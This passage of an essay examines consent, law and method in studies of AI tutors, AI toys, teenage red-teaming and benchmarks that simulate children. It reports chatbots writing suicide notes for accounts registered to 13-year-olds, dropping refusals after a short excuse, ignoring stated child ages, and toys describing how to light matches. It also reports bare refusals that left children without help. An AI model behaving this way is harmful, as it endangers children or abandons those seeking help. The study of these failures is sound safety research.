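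Headteachers consented on the pupils' behalf, and the plan went through internal and independent academic ethics reviews. Harrison and colleagues argue that the activities were low-risk and routine, and that requiring parents to sign a form can bias a sample because some kinds of family return it more often than others. That concern is reasonable, but the trial lost 31% of its pupils, and more from the control group than from the Medly group, so it had a possible source of bias even without the forms. Researchers can instead notify parents and let them opt out, which usually loses far fewer families.

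The strongest trial of 2026 probably was one that tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor made by the non-profit Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. It lasted much longer than the others, and Khan Academy had no part in designing or running it, according to its founder, Sal Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that access to Khanmigo and Khan Academy's exercises raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as those exercises do without AI.

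Pupils rarely used the tutor, Khanmigo. The typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes similar trouble in a test of an AI reading tutor in two districts.

Oreopoulos and Low do not mention consent or ethical review in their abstract. They do report that pupils used Khanmigo during remedial maths sessions they already attended every day, and that it coached them instead of giving answers, both of which would matter under American law.

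### What American law requires of a school trial

A trial like the one in Tennessee fits the Common Rule's exemption for normal educational practices. Federal research rules do not require a parent's permission or a child's assent for an exempt study, though a school district may still ask for them.

The Education Department has its own version of Subpart D (in 34 CFR part 97) for research on children that it conducts or supports. This version uses the same risk categories, with the Secretary of Education in place of the Secretary of HHS. It extends the rules to more studies of schoolchildren, but it keeps the exemption for normal educational practices and so still leaves out most comparisons of AI tutors.

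Under the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, a federal law from the 1970s, schools need a parent's written consent before they require a pupil to take part in a survey, analysis or evaluation that is funded by the Education Department and reveals any of eight kinds of sensitive information. These include mental health problems, sexual behaviour, religious beliefs and family income. If the department does not fund the survey, schools that receive its money must still notify parents and let them opt their children out. The law probably does not apply when a pupil volunteers equally private information, such as by telling a maths chatbot about a parent's drinking.

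The amendment's regulations also let parents inspect the teaching materials in federally supported programmes that explore "new or unproven teaching methods". An AI tutor seems to fit that description. A parent might therefore be able to see the tutor's standing instructions to give hints, but not the replies it will write.

Children's privacy law requires an online service to get a parent's consent before it collects personal data from a child under 13. FTC guidance lets a school consent in the parent's place if the company uses the data only for education. In 2024 the FTC proposed adding this exception to its binding rule and letting companies also use the data to improve the same product, but it left the change out of the final 2025 rule. How far a school's consent covers a company's experiments therefore remains unclear. The consent also covers only data, so a school that lets an AI tutor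 store a child's answers has not agreed to let the company choose at random between two ways of teaching that child.

### Pearson's own experiment

Pearson's test of encouraging messages, which Meyer used to defend company experiments, fell outside all of these rules. Education Week reported in 2018 that the company had tried the messages on more than 9,000 students at 165 American colleges and universities without asking the students or the institutions. Most of the students were probably adults, but the same test in software for schools would have involved children.

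Without federal funding, neither the Common Rule nor the Education Department's version of Subpart D would have applied. The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment puts duties on schools and on programmes that the department funds, and its rules on surveys about private life would not cover a count of the problems a pupil attempts. It also restricts the use of pupils' personal data for marketing, but exempts data that a company collects only to develop, evaluate or provide educational products. The children's privacy law would not have applied to pupils aged 13 or over, and for younger ones the school's consent to the software might have been enough.

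The most likely exception is Maryland's research law, which applies regardless of who funds a study. Pearson's researchers presented the results at an academic conference, so the company's position under that law would have been as weak as Facebook's. It could still have relied on the exemption for normal educational practices, since telling pupils to keep trying is an ordinary part of teaching.

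Outside Maryland, the test would have been free of the rules because of who ran and paid for it, not because its messages were mild. A vendor could randomly switch off a tutor's instruction not to give answers without coming under the same rules. The plain tutor that hurt exam scores in Turkey had no such instruction.

### Is a chatbot a "normal educational practice"?

If an American university asked for an exemption to repeat the Turkish trial, someone would have to decide whether using a chatbot is a normal practice. In 2023 that was doubtful. Since then, K-12 Dive has reported that the number of pupils using Khanmigo rose from 40,000 to 700,000 in a single year, and that Khan Academy expected more than a million in 2025–26. AI tutors have become normal because schools adopted them, whether or not anyone had shown that they work. This is a weakness in the exemption, and the daily-life standard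 for minimal risk shares it.

Still, a practice can be "normal" without being proven, because otherwise the exemption would cover only comparisons that nobody needs to make. The more useful condition is that the study must be unlikely to harm pupils' opportunity to learn what the curriculum requires. A tool that predictably leads pupils to skip the thinking is better counted as a loss of that opportunity. A defender of the plain tutor could argue that every class had the same lesson, problems and amount of time, so the opportunity was equal and some pupils wasted it. But on that reading, hardly any software could fail the condition.

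The decision whether to exempt a trial also has to come before the results. An exemption would have been defensible in 2023, when researchers could suspect but did not know that a plain chatbot would hurt learning. It would be hard to defend now. The evidence isn't limited to one Turkish school, since *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study in which an AI assistant lowered college students' grades. The guarded tutor had no significant effect on exam scores, so a trial of a similar tutor should still qualify. Whoever decides therefore needs to know how the tutor responds when a pupil asks for the answer, and should reconsider the exemption if the vendor changes that response during the trial.

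Losing the exemption would not stop such a trial. A board would probably decide that the risk is minimal, then either require one parent's permission and the pupil's assent or waive those requirements. It could also ask about grades.

The exemption has a larger gap, because its conditions cover only learning and the assessment of teachers. A tutor that taught fractions well but responded badly to a pupil who mentioned self-harm could still qualify. Even in Sierra Leone, where classes stayed remarkably focused, about 2,900 of the 113,344 messages came from off-topic conversations. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), found that researchers had hardly examined how AI affects pupils' emotional and social development.

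### Rollouts, evidence and bans

The main defence of company experiments is that releasing a product untested exposes more people, and this applies to schools too. In Turkey, roughly 300 pupils used the plain tutor for four sessions. Schools gave AI tutors to hundreds of thousands of pupils without a control group, so nobody could have detected a fall in scores like the one in Turkey. US states encouraged this. K-12 Dive reported that Indiana supported AI tutoring at 112 schools in 2023–24 and that Iowa began a $3 million reading project in 2024. The results from Tennessee did not come out until August 2026.

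This is a good argument for running trials and waiting for their results, but a weaker one for running them without asking anyone, because the team in Sierra Leone obtained agreement from both parents and pupils and still completed a large trial within a school term. It also has little bearing on experiments like Pearson's, in which the company decides whether anyone else will learn the outcome.

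Few studies can show how AI affects learning in schools, but the number is growing. In their first review, Fesler and colleagues found more than 800 papers on AI in schools but only 20 with strong causal evidence, and no high-quality causal study of pupils in American schools. The AI Hub for Education's updated review, also titled *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), counted 52 causal studies by November 2026, and five of the new ones involved pupils in American schools. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) reported a total of 1,686 papers, so about 3% could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

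Trials can also reach pupils indirectly. FutureEd described a newer Turkish experiment on how AI affects teaching, run by Alp Sungu, one of the researchers behind the 2023 trial, with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils. Sungu suspects that teachers let AI write lesson plans and homework with too little of their own input. Pupils in such a study may never use a chatbot, but they are taught lessons it helped write, and they would not learn this from a consent form given only to teachers.

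The two largest American school districts restricted pupils' use of generative AI in September 2026. According to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026), New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Unlike any of the federal rules, a ban lets a district prevent a product test without having to prove that the test is research, because a vendor cannot experiment on pupils who do not use its product.

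But a ban that also covers trials would keep those pupils out of the studies that could show whether the ban is justified. It would also make it harder to describe chatbot use as a normal practice in those schools, so a trial there would be more likely to need full review. Pupils can still do their homework with an ordinary chatbot, which will often give them the answer if they ask. These bans would keep schools from offering a guarded tutor, the version that did no measurable harm in Turkey, and pupils are more likely to get one from a school than at home.

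## AI toys and teenage testers: studies in which children agree to take part

Researchers who study AI toys need the cooperation of children who can't yet read a consent form and may not be sure whether the toy is alive. In the spring of 2025, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge observed 14 children playing with Gabbo, a soft robot from the company Curio that holds conversations using generative AI. According to *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys*, this was the first study to watch a group of children play with an AI toy already on sale.

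### Small children and a talking toy

The children in *A super-duper awesome pet* were three to five years old, according to its abstract. The researchers worked with Babyzone, an early-years charity, and filmed the sessions at children's centres in London. Afterwards they interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation along.

Gabbo responded poorly to feelings and pretend play. When a five-year-old told it "I love you", it replied with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided", according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", Gabbo replied that it was a happy little bot and that the fun should continue. Another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, and it said it couldn't open it and changed the subject. It also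 mistook parents' voices for the child's. Children still hugged and kissed it, although Goodacre cautioned that this might only reflect their vivid imaginations.

The university's announcement does not describe how the researchers obtained parents' permission or judged whether a child was willing. Many American review boards ask for formal assent only from children aged about seven or older. With younger children, researchers usually explain the activity briefly, then watch for signs of refusal, such as turning away, going quiet or heading for the door. Having a parent in the room helps, because a parent can tell boredom from distress. But a child absorbed in a new toy has not necessarily agreed to be studied, and a three-year-old can hardly agree meaningfully to the filming.

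*Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Washington study in which researchers observed eight children aged 6 to 11 with three Curio toys over two sessions in October 2025. Parents consented in writing, and the children assented after receiving age-appropriate materials about the study's aims, risks and privacy protections. Families could withdraw at any time without penalty. A review board approved the procedures, and the adults running the sessions had training in ethics and child safety. The children belonged to a standing design group and already knew the adults, which probably made it easier to speak up but may also have made refusing feel like letting friends down.

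The children could leave the study more easily than they could stop the toy. The adults had taught them that "go to sleep" would end a conversation, but children tried other phrases. A boy the paper calls Elias told the toy to go to bed, then asked it to go to bed "for like two seconds", but it kept offering things to do. He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". It shut down only after an adult gave more help. A child's assent means little if the child cannot end the part of the study that bothers them, so a researcher should be ready to switch the toy off.

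Assent to a study also doesn't settle what the manufacturer may do with the recordings. Dangol and colleagues stored anonymised data on university servers, but they got the conversation logs from Curio's app. A form that covers only the university's copy leaves out the logs held by the company.

### What adults found without a child

U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested AI toys without any children. For its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), adults bought and questioned four toys: FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, Curio's Grok (not the xAI chatbot of the same name), Robot MINI and Miko 3. Some of the toys said where a child could find matches or knives. Two sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving.

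Kumma was the worst of the toys tested. Combs (2025) reports that it gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexually explicit topics in conversations lasting more than ten minutes. Murray and colleagues add that one toy introduced sexual ideas that the testers had not raised. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report was published, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear. By the following month Kumma was on sale again, and PIRG found that it no longer taught children to light matches or discussed kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

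No reasonable ethics committee would let researchers encourage a four-year-old to ask an AI teddy bear about matches to see how it responds. An adult can ask instead, and can repeat the question fifty times in different words, which matters because a chatbot may answer safely forty-nine times and fail once. Small observation studies often miss rare faults. If a fault affects one child in a hundred, the chance that it affects none of 14 children is about 87% (0.99¹⁴).

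Adult testers are less likely than children to discover how a toy handles a three-year-old's pronunciation, or what happens when a child offers it an imaginary present. They also react differently. An article published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes a stuffed toy that ran low on battery and told a five-year-old boy to find a charger. The toy didn't suggest asking a parent, so he began searching the house. An adult tester would probably have fetched a charger and thought nothing of it.

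In *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys*, R.J. Cross of PIRG considers failed guardrails fixable, but worries separately about toys that become too good at being a child's best friend. In hands-on tests, Common Sense Media (2026) found design features that create emotional attachment, and it rated AI toys an unacceptable risk for young children. Adults can identify such features, but finding out whether children become attached, and whether that harms them, would require following real children for months. Neither the Cambridge study nor the one in Washington did that.

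Dangol and colleagues also asked about harm more gently, by giving the children comic strips in which a toy did something upsetting, such as revealing a secret to the family or demanding money to remember a child's friends, and asking them to finish the story. In the story about the secret, Elias drew himself throwing the toy in the bin, while a girl wanted an apology and decided to tell it no more secrets. The drawings can't show what either child would really do, but the researchers could collect them without exposing any child to a toy that actually behaved this way.

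### What toy safety law requires before sale

Kumma reached the shops because toy safety law mostly covers toys as physical objects. In the United States, a toy for children aged 12 or under must pass tests at an accepted laboratory, and the manufacturer or importer must certify that it meets the federal toy standard. The standard covers hazards such as small parts, sharp edges, magnets and toxic materials, but includes no test of conversation. The Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 498 violation notices for toys in the first half of 2025. The violations that Murray and colleagues break down concern lead, phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic) and labels. A toy that tells a child how to light a match might count as defective under the Commission's general powers, but this would normally be argued only after the toy was on sale, and nearly all recalls are voluntary.

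The European Union's 2009 directive requires that toys not endanger health or safety in foreseeable use, given how children behave. Its detailed requirements concern physical, chemical, electrical and similar hazards, though the general requirement could be read as covering dangerous advice. Most manufacturers may assess their own toys. A regulation adopted in 2025 will replace the directive from August 2030 and requires manufacturers to consider, where relevant, whether a digital toy poses a risk to children's mental health. This comes much closer to covering a toy's conversations with children, but a manufacturer could presumably make the assessment without observing any children.

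Great Britain's 2011 toy regulations follow the older European approach. Since 2024, connected products sold in the United Kingdom must also meet basic security rules, such as a ban on universal default passwords. The security rules make it harder for a stranger to hack a toy, but they do not cover how the toy responds to a sad three-year-old.

The Cambridge researchers want clearer regulation and safety labels, and they urge manufacturers to test toys with children before release. This would be better than selling the toys untested, but it would also mean many more company studies of small children. In the United States, a privately funded play test would usually fall outside the Common Rule and Subpart D, so a law that required such tests would need its own rules on parental permission and children's assent.

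### Teenagers who try to break AI systems

The children in the Washington study tested their toys harder than anyone had asked them to. One boy set increasingly difficult sums and cheered when the toy could not answer. Others insulted the toy, threatened to throw it in the ocean and asked whether it was evil. One said he wanted to "kill" it, but the toy misheard this as a remark about rocks. Because the toy kept giving friendly replies, the children learned that they could go further.

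In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), Solyst, Peng and colleagues ran two-hour workshops with 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17. The teenagers tried to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and Google's search suggestions by getting an output they considered wrong, objectionable or harmful. They then had a 15-minute lesson on bias and tried again. Finally, they compared images from two similar prompts, such as "soccer player" and "ballet dancer", and wrote a report on any harm they saw.

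The teenagers all found problems. The researchers agreed with all 32 log entries in which a teenager claimed to have broken a system, and saw real harm in 19 of the 20 final reports. Prompts about identity, such as race, gender or occupation, rose from 11% of all prompts before the lesson to 48% after it. The lesson clearly directed attention to bias, but Solyst and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have narrowed the search. This matters because teenagers are most useful to developers when they look where adults would not.

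Some testers drew on their own knowledge. One girl who crocheted saw that the stitches in a generated garment were impossible, and another who knew about sharks spotted the wrong species. Two tried the slang term "brain rot", which one of them chose because only people her age used it. But an adult who crochets would have noticed the stitches too, and no adults did the same tasks for comparison, so the study cannot show that adults would have missed these faults.

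Better evidence comes from *Understanding Gen Alpha’s Digital Language* (2025), whose first author, Mehta, was a middle-school pupil. Mehta and Giunchiglia asked 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and 24 children aged 11 to 14 to interpret expressions that young people use online, such as "let him cook", which can be encouragement or mockery. The table gives the scores from 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’*.

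| Who interpreted the expressions | Basic meaning | Meaning in context | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 11–14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Professional moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |

404 Media reported that four AI models scored about as well as the parents. The test favoured the children, because focus groups of the same age had helped the researchers understand the expressions. Even so, the gap on safety risk is large, and it concerns the insults that a moderation system must catch. The children's task was fairly mild, since they explained phrases in their own words and did not have to provoke a chatbot into bullying them.

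### Safeguards, and the right to be heard

In the workshops run by Solyst and colleagues, parents gave permission and the teenagers assented. The researchers told the teenagers they could skip any question or activity, and paid them $10 an hour, which the review board considered too low to pressure anyone into joining. To protect privacy, they recorded laptop screens without sound and did not film the whole session. They also told the teenagers not to enter personal information or anything inappropriate for school.

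That last rule limits what teenagers type, but not what the system shows them. One girl typed "why is my", and the search bar suggested "why is my wife yelling at me". She said the results made her uncomfortable. Her upset was minor, and inappropriate content made up less than 3% of the problems the group identified, but surprise and disgust were the most common emotions in the final reports. The final format produced the best reports but was less pleasant than the earlier, looser activities, which had involved more laughter and conversation.

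*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes an emotional toll on adults, too, when they provoked models into stereotyping their own group, although the experience also made them more aware of the risks. One participant suggested making red teaming a compulsory school subject. In *The Right to Red-Team*, Walton and Bae (2025) also want schools to teach it, because they see it as a skill citizens need.

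Large exercises have been more cautious. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a national red-teaming pilot in late 2024 that any US resident aged 18 or over could try to join. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) used child-safety experts to evaluate chatbots, and notes that involving young people directly, especially those in vulnerable circumstances, raises substantial methodological problems. Experts can recognise many dangers, but they can't always judge how a reply feels to the person who needed it. The Fulcrum's *Teens Are Confiding in AI. Instead, They Should Help Shape It* describes a transgender teenager who was put off using Planned Parenthood's sexual-health chatbot after trying it and finding it "not so inclusive".

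Keeping minors out altogether also conflicts with their right to be heard. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in all matters affecting them, and requires adults to give those views due weight. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the convention. In its guidance on AI and children, UNICEF likewise asks developers to include children in designing AI systems. But the convention also makes the child's best interests a primary consideration and calls for guidelines to protect children from harmful material, which is what red teamers try to make AI systems produce.

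A child can be heard without reading the worst outputs, so hearing children and protecting them conflict less than they seem to. Teenagers could write prompts in their own slang for adults to run, then judge the replies after the adults had removed the most disturbing ones. This would make the testing less effective, because a good tester adapts to each answer and the adults might remove a reply whose significance only a teenager would see. That still seems a reasonable trade-off when the subject is suicide or sexual abuse. Giving children's views the "due weight" the convention requires also depends on developers acting on the reports. One teenager in the workshops doubted that companies would, because "they just want money".

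### Which Subpart D category applies

A board could probably treat a workshop on image searches and autocomplete as minimal risk under section 46.404, because the participants already use such tools at home. It could probably treat watching a child play with an ordinary AI toy the same way, if an adult stayed close by.

A session in which fifteen-year-olds tried to make a companion chatbot encourage self-harm would be much harder to classify. If the board found more than minimal risk, the researchers might argue under section 46.405 that the teenagers benefit directly by learning how chatbots fail. Solyst and colleagues make a good case that auditing teaches something, but a lesson with milder examples could teach much the same thing, so the benefit would not justify exposing the teenagers to disturbing outputs.

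Section 46.406 covers only studies of the children's own disorder or condition. A teenager with an eating disorder could qualify to test a chatbot's advice on extreme diets more easily than a healthy classmate, even though the advice is more likely to hurt the teenager with the disorder. A board could still refuse the study if it judged that reading diet tips on purpose is not close enough to what that teenager already experiences. Section 46.407 might cover the session as research on a serious threat to children's welfare, but the national experts would surely ask why adults could not write the prompts.

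All of this applies only if the teenagers are research subjects. Solyst and colleagues' participants clearly were, because the study examined how young people audit AI. If a company hired the same 17 teenagers only to find faults in its chatbot, they would be testers. Subpart D would probably not apply, even if federal money paid for the work. The teenagers would have whatever protection employment law gives young workers, but that law was not designed to address disturbing chatbot replies.

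## Adults and software posing as children in safety tests

Most tests of whether a chatbot is safe for children use adults or software in place of children. An adult opens an account with a false date of birth, a script sends messages that a child might write, or a language model plays the child. Researchers can repeat these tests thousands of times, but the results depend on how closely the stand-in resembles a child.

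### Adults with teenage accounts

The advocacy group Common Sense Media has its staff and outside experts pose as teenagers to test AI products. In the spring of 2025 it worked with Stanford School of Medicine's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation to assess companion chatbots, including Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. It concluded in *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) that these products posed an unacceptable risk to anyone under 18. That September, Robbie Torney, the group's head of AI assessments, told a Senate committee that testers in the wider programme used accounts modelled on teenagers and covered self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, dangerous advice and mental health crises (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025).

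Common Sense Media also assessed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, with teenage protections switched on where the companies offered them. It credited the companies with improvements in suicide prevention, but found that the chatbots missed warning signs of other conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders, mania and psychosis. The conditions it tested affect about 20% of young people.

These assessments produce ratings rather than failure rates. Testers play teenagers who range from curious to vulnerable to provocative, and often send the same prompt several times because a chatbot's answers vary. Researchers and expert advisers then judge how likely and how serious each harm is, according to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. The method does include one fixed threshold, which currently requires a product to recognise at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures.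 Checking this takes many trials. If a test used 20 disclosures and allowed one miss, a chatbot with a true recognition rate of 90% would still pass about 39% of the time.

The institute gets some of its money from companies whose products it rates. It says it has full editorial independence, and its harsh ratings make that believable, but a parent reading a favourable rating would want to know about the funding.

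The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, counted ChatGPT's failures in a test in the summer of 2025. Its researchers registered three accounts as 13-year-olds in the United States. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* describes "Bridget" as depressed and having suicidal thoughts, "Sophie" as fixated on losing weight, and "Brad" as wanting to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. Each account had 20 prepared prompts and up to two hours of conversation. Within two minutes of registration, ChatGPT gave Brad a plan for getting drunk, and after 72 minutes it wrote suicide notes for Bridget. When it refused a request, a short excuse was usually enough to change its answer.

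The researchers then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API, which lets software use a model directly, and labelled the 1,200 responses by hand. They judged 638 (53%) harmful, according to *Fake Friend* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). Of these, 297 also suggested a follow-up. Education Week (2025) reported that all the follow-ups encouraged further harmful behaviour, but CCDH says this of only some of them.

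CCDH chose prompts about dangerous subjects, so the 53% figure does not mean that half of teenagers' conversations go wrong. The responses came through the API rather than the teenage accounts, so the model had no registered age, and only the prompt could indicate that the user was a child. The 1,200 responses also came from only 60 prompts. If a prompt nearly always gets the same kind of answer, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 1,200 unrelated questions.

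The conversations on the teenage accounts are stronger evidence for the narrower point that OpenAI's product produced the replies even though the user had given it an age of 13. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of these exchanges and found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then gave detailed, personalised plans for it, as PBS News' *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports.

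### A script that tells five chatbots its age

Adults needed hours to hold a few conversations for CCDH, but Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026) automated the process in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*. Their program controlled a computer's mouse and keyboard and ran 1,050 separate chats, with 4,890 exchanges, between December 2025 and January 2026. They tested whether ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity could tell that a user was a child, and whether they would act on it. All five companies' policies barred children under 13, although Google allowed them to use Gemini through parent-supervised accounts.

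The researchers wrote prompts in the voice of children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling to match. Some stated the child's age, birthday or school grade. Others only hinted at it, through a second-grade maths sum or a question about a television programme for that age. After each prompt, the program asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. It ended every chat by asking for a short poem about dogs, to see whether the chatbot had blocked the user.

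When the script stated the child's age in a single message, the chatbots identified the user as under 13 in 93% of cases. They did so only 19% of the time after a single hint, and 42% of the time after six hints in one chat. No chatbot blocked a user it had identified as a child. In 360 of the chats, the simulated child had explicitly stated its age or grade.

Figueira and colleagues accuse the chatbots of "willful ignorance", partly because some insisted that a self-declared child was older. ChatGPT told one simulated five-year-old the right age, then said in the same reply that it was joking and the user was 16. The accusation seems too strong for cases where chatbots guessed the wrong age from hints, since most users are adults and an adult age is a sensible first guess. It is fairer as a criticism of the companies, which had promised to keep young children out but built products that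 took no action when children stated their age.

The program used the chatbots without logging in, because creating 1,050 separate accounts would have been impractical. An age-prediction system such as OpenAI's would therefore have had little information for estimating a user's age. The audit shows how chatbots respond to a child who uses them in a browser without logging in, and companies may do better with children who have accounts.

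### Four benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring method, used to compare many models. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early one for children. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) introduced KIDBench in May 2026, and *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) added a benchmark the following month that also covers adults who might use AI to harm a child. KORA, a child-safety testing project, has published results for models and, in *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, for the apps built on them.

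| Benchmark | Items | Who wrote them | Who graded the answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-Child-LLM | 200 prompts, half for ages 7–12 and half for 13–17 | Researchers, partly by adapting tests meant for adults | Trained people | 8 models gave safe answers 71.5% to 95.0% of the time |
| KIDBench | 500 prompts and 100 conversation scenarios, ages 7–11 | Researchers, from adults' online accounts of what children ask | One language model | 13 models scored 2.74 to 3.31 out of 5 when nothing showed that the user was a child |
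| CAREBench | 500 prompts from simulated children and from people who might harm them | Language models, with specialists reviewing the sensitive categories | Three language models, adjusted to match parents and a psychologist | 7 models gave unacceptable answers 2.3% to 58.0% of the time |
| KORA (models) | Scenarios for 25 risks, ages 7–17 | GPT-4o | A language model | 32 models failed nearly half the scenarios on average |
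| KORA Apps | 1,144 conversations, ages 10–17 | The same generator | The same judge | 11 apps failed 47% of the conversations |

The scores depend heavily on the choice of prompts. On Safe-Child-LLM, GPT-4o gave safe answers about 94.5% of the time, just behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the small open models Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B scored 74.2% and 71.5%. In the same year, CCDH tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, and judged more than half of its responses harmful. Both results can be right, because CCDH wrote its prompts around three teenagers already in trouble, whereas the benchmark mixes serious requests with pranks and stereotypes.

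CAREBench and KORA also rate GPT-5.4 differently. It did worst on CAREBench, failing 58.0% of the prompts, yet Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety and the Results are Concerning* places it near the top for online safety and for physical and legal safety. This is partly because eight of CAREBench's twelve risk areas concern someone who wants to exploit a child, such as a groomer or a blackmailer, and GPT-5.4 did badly in many of them. KORA tests only what a model says to the child. A parent choosing a chatbot for a daughter would care more about what KORA tests, while a regulator has reason to care about both.

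Claude Fable 5 had the best result on CAREBench, at 2.3%, and Claude Opus 4.6 also did better than most. Both are Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 is also one of the benchmark's three judges and carries 70% of the weight in the final score. That looks like a conflict of interest, but bias among the judges is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 2% to 58%. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights to match human judgements, and when the judges accepted one answer to a prompt and rejected another, people preferred the accepted answer 89.3% of the time.

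Researchers also disagree about what a good answer is. On CAREBench, a model that refused every request would pass 99.9% of the time, because the benchmark is not designed to measure excessive refusal. Arif and colleagues count a bare refusal as a failure if the child needed help. They found that 83.8% of answers to children's questions about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. Of 65 answers to children whose parent or relative might be hurting them, about a quarter advised the child, without qualification, to go to a parent or family member, which could send the child back to the person responsible.

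Models score much higher when they are told that the user is a child. On KIDBench, a stated age of 7 to 11 raised the average score by 1.67 points, and every model then scored above 3.8. Herlin reports an average gain of 26 percentage points on KORA's benchmark. Models can evidently answer children better than they do by default. Some of the low KIDBench scores are therefore less serious than they look, because it is reasonable for a model to write for an adult when nothing indicates the user's age.

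KORA's app tests come closest to what a child would experience, because a language model plays the child in the app's own interface, with the app's usual safeguards in place. The best app got a B and the worst an E. Ten of the eleven apps let the simulated child give a full name, home address and school routine without any caution. Apps made for education did better than companions and general assistants. But KORA ran only four conversations per risk in each app. If an app fails one time in four on a particular risk, there is a 32% chance that all four conversations will miss it, so the overall scores are more reliable than the results for individual risks.

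### How well the stand-ins resemble children

The researchers have tried to check whether their simulated children are realistic. Arif and colleagues asked three people to rate 100 questions from their simulated child. The raters considered 70% clearly childlike, 26% slightly off and 4% not childlike. For CAREBench, a clinical psychologist reviewed prompts about mental illness and therapy and rated 73% very realistic.

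These checks show that adults think the prompts sound like children, but Mehta and Giunchiglia's study of young people's slang showed that adults are not very good judges of this. If the people who write and grade a test miss what an expression means, a chatbot can miss it too and still get full marks.

The prompts may be unrealistic in content as well as wording. In Safe-Child-LLM, 38 of the 100 prompts for the younger group concern illegal activities. Jiao and colleagues argue that these reflect mischief and curiosity, but that share seems high for children who may be only seven. A list of dangerous requests also leaves out most of what the children in Washington did with their AI toys. Those interactions can matter too, such as when a toy gives an odd reply to a child who only wants it to stop.

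A language model that plays a child has a further weakness, because it presumably learned how children talk largely from text by and about them that adults selected or wrote. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) simulates children at four stages of development, which avoids treating a six-year-old and a sixteen-year-old alike. But a model that follows a textbook description of a stage may be more typical of that stage than any actual child.

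None of these tests compared its simulated children with real ones. Figueira and colleagues wrote their own prompts because they knew of no collection of children's conversations with chatbots, and KORA admits it cannot be sure its simulated child talks to AI as children do. Torney, in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, lists the quality of these stand-ins among the field's unsettled basic questions. Common Sense Media is now working on those questions with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

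Researchers could ask real and simulated teenagers to chat about homework, friendships and hobbies, then check whether the chatbot responds to both groups in the same way. With the teenagers' assent and their parents' permission, a review board would probably find minimal risk. The comparison would not show how a suicidal teenager writes, but if the simulation failed on everyday subjects, there would be little reason to trust it on suicide.

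For the more serious subjects, companies already have the evidence in their records. Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymised data on how children use their products. Sharing it would need care, because a conversation about a child's family and school can identify the child even without a name.

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who make or use collections of red-teaming prompts for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, and found that they tend to overlook who the user is and the setting of the conversation. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that the instructions testers receive also affect which harms they find.

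Tests with simulated children can prove that a fault exists. If a chatbot writes a suicide note for an account registered to a 13-year-old, the company needs to fix that, even if the user was really an adult or a program. Such tests are much less useful for estimating how many children will encounter the fault, or for showing that a product is safe. These limits will matter more as laws such as California's Adam's Law give benchmarks an official role.

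### Short tests and slow harms

Some of the people harmed had used ChatGPT for weeks or months, far longer than any of these tests last. CAREBench and Safe-Child-LLM evaluate the answer to a single prompt, KIDBench's conversations last five turns, and KORA describes its conversations as short.

On KIDBench, a model's answers can get worse within five turns. The largest average fall from a model's first answer to its worst later one was 0.96 points out of 5. Weaker models declined most. They mainly became less supportive and refused more often without explanation, but harmful content did not generally increase. Stating the child's age improved the answers but did not significantly slow the decline.

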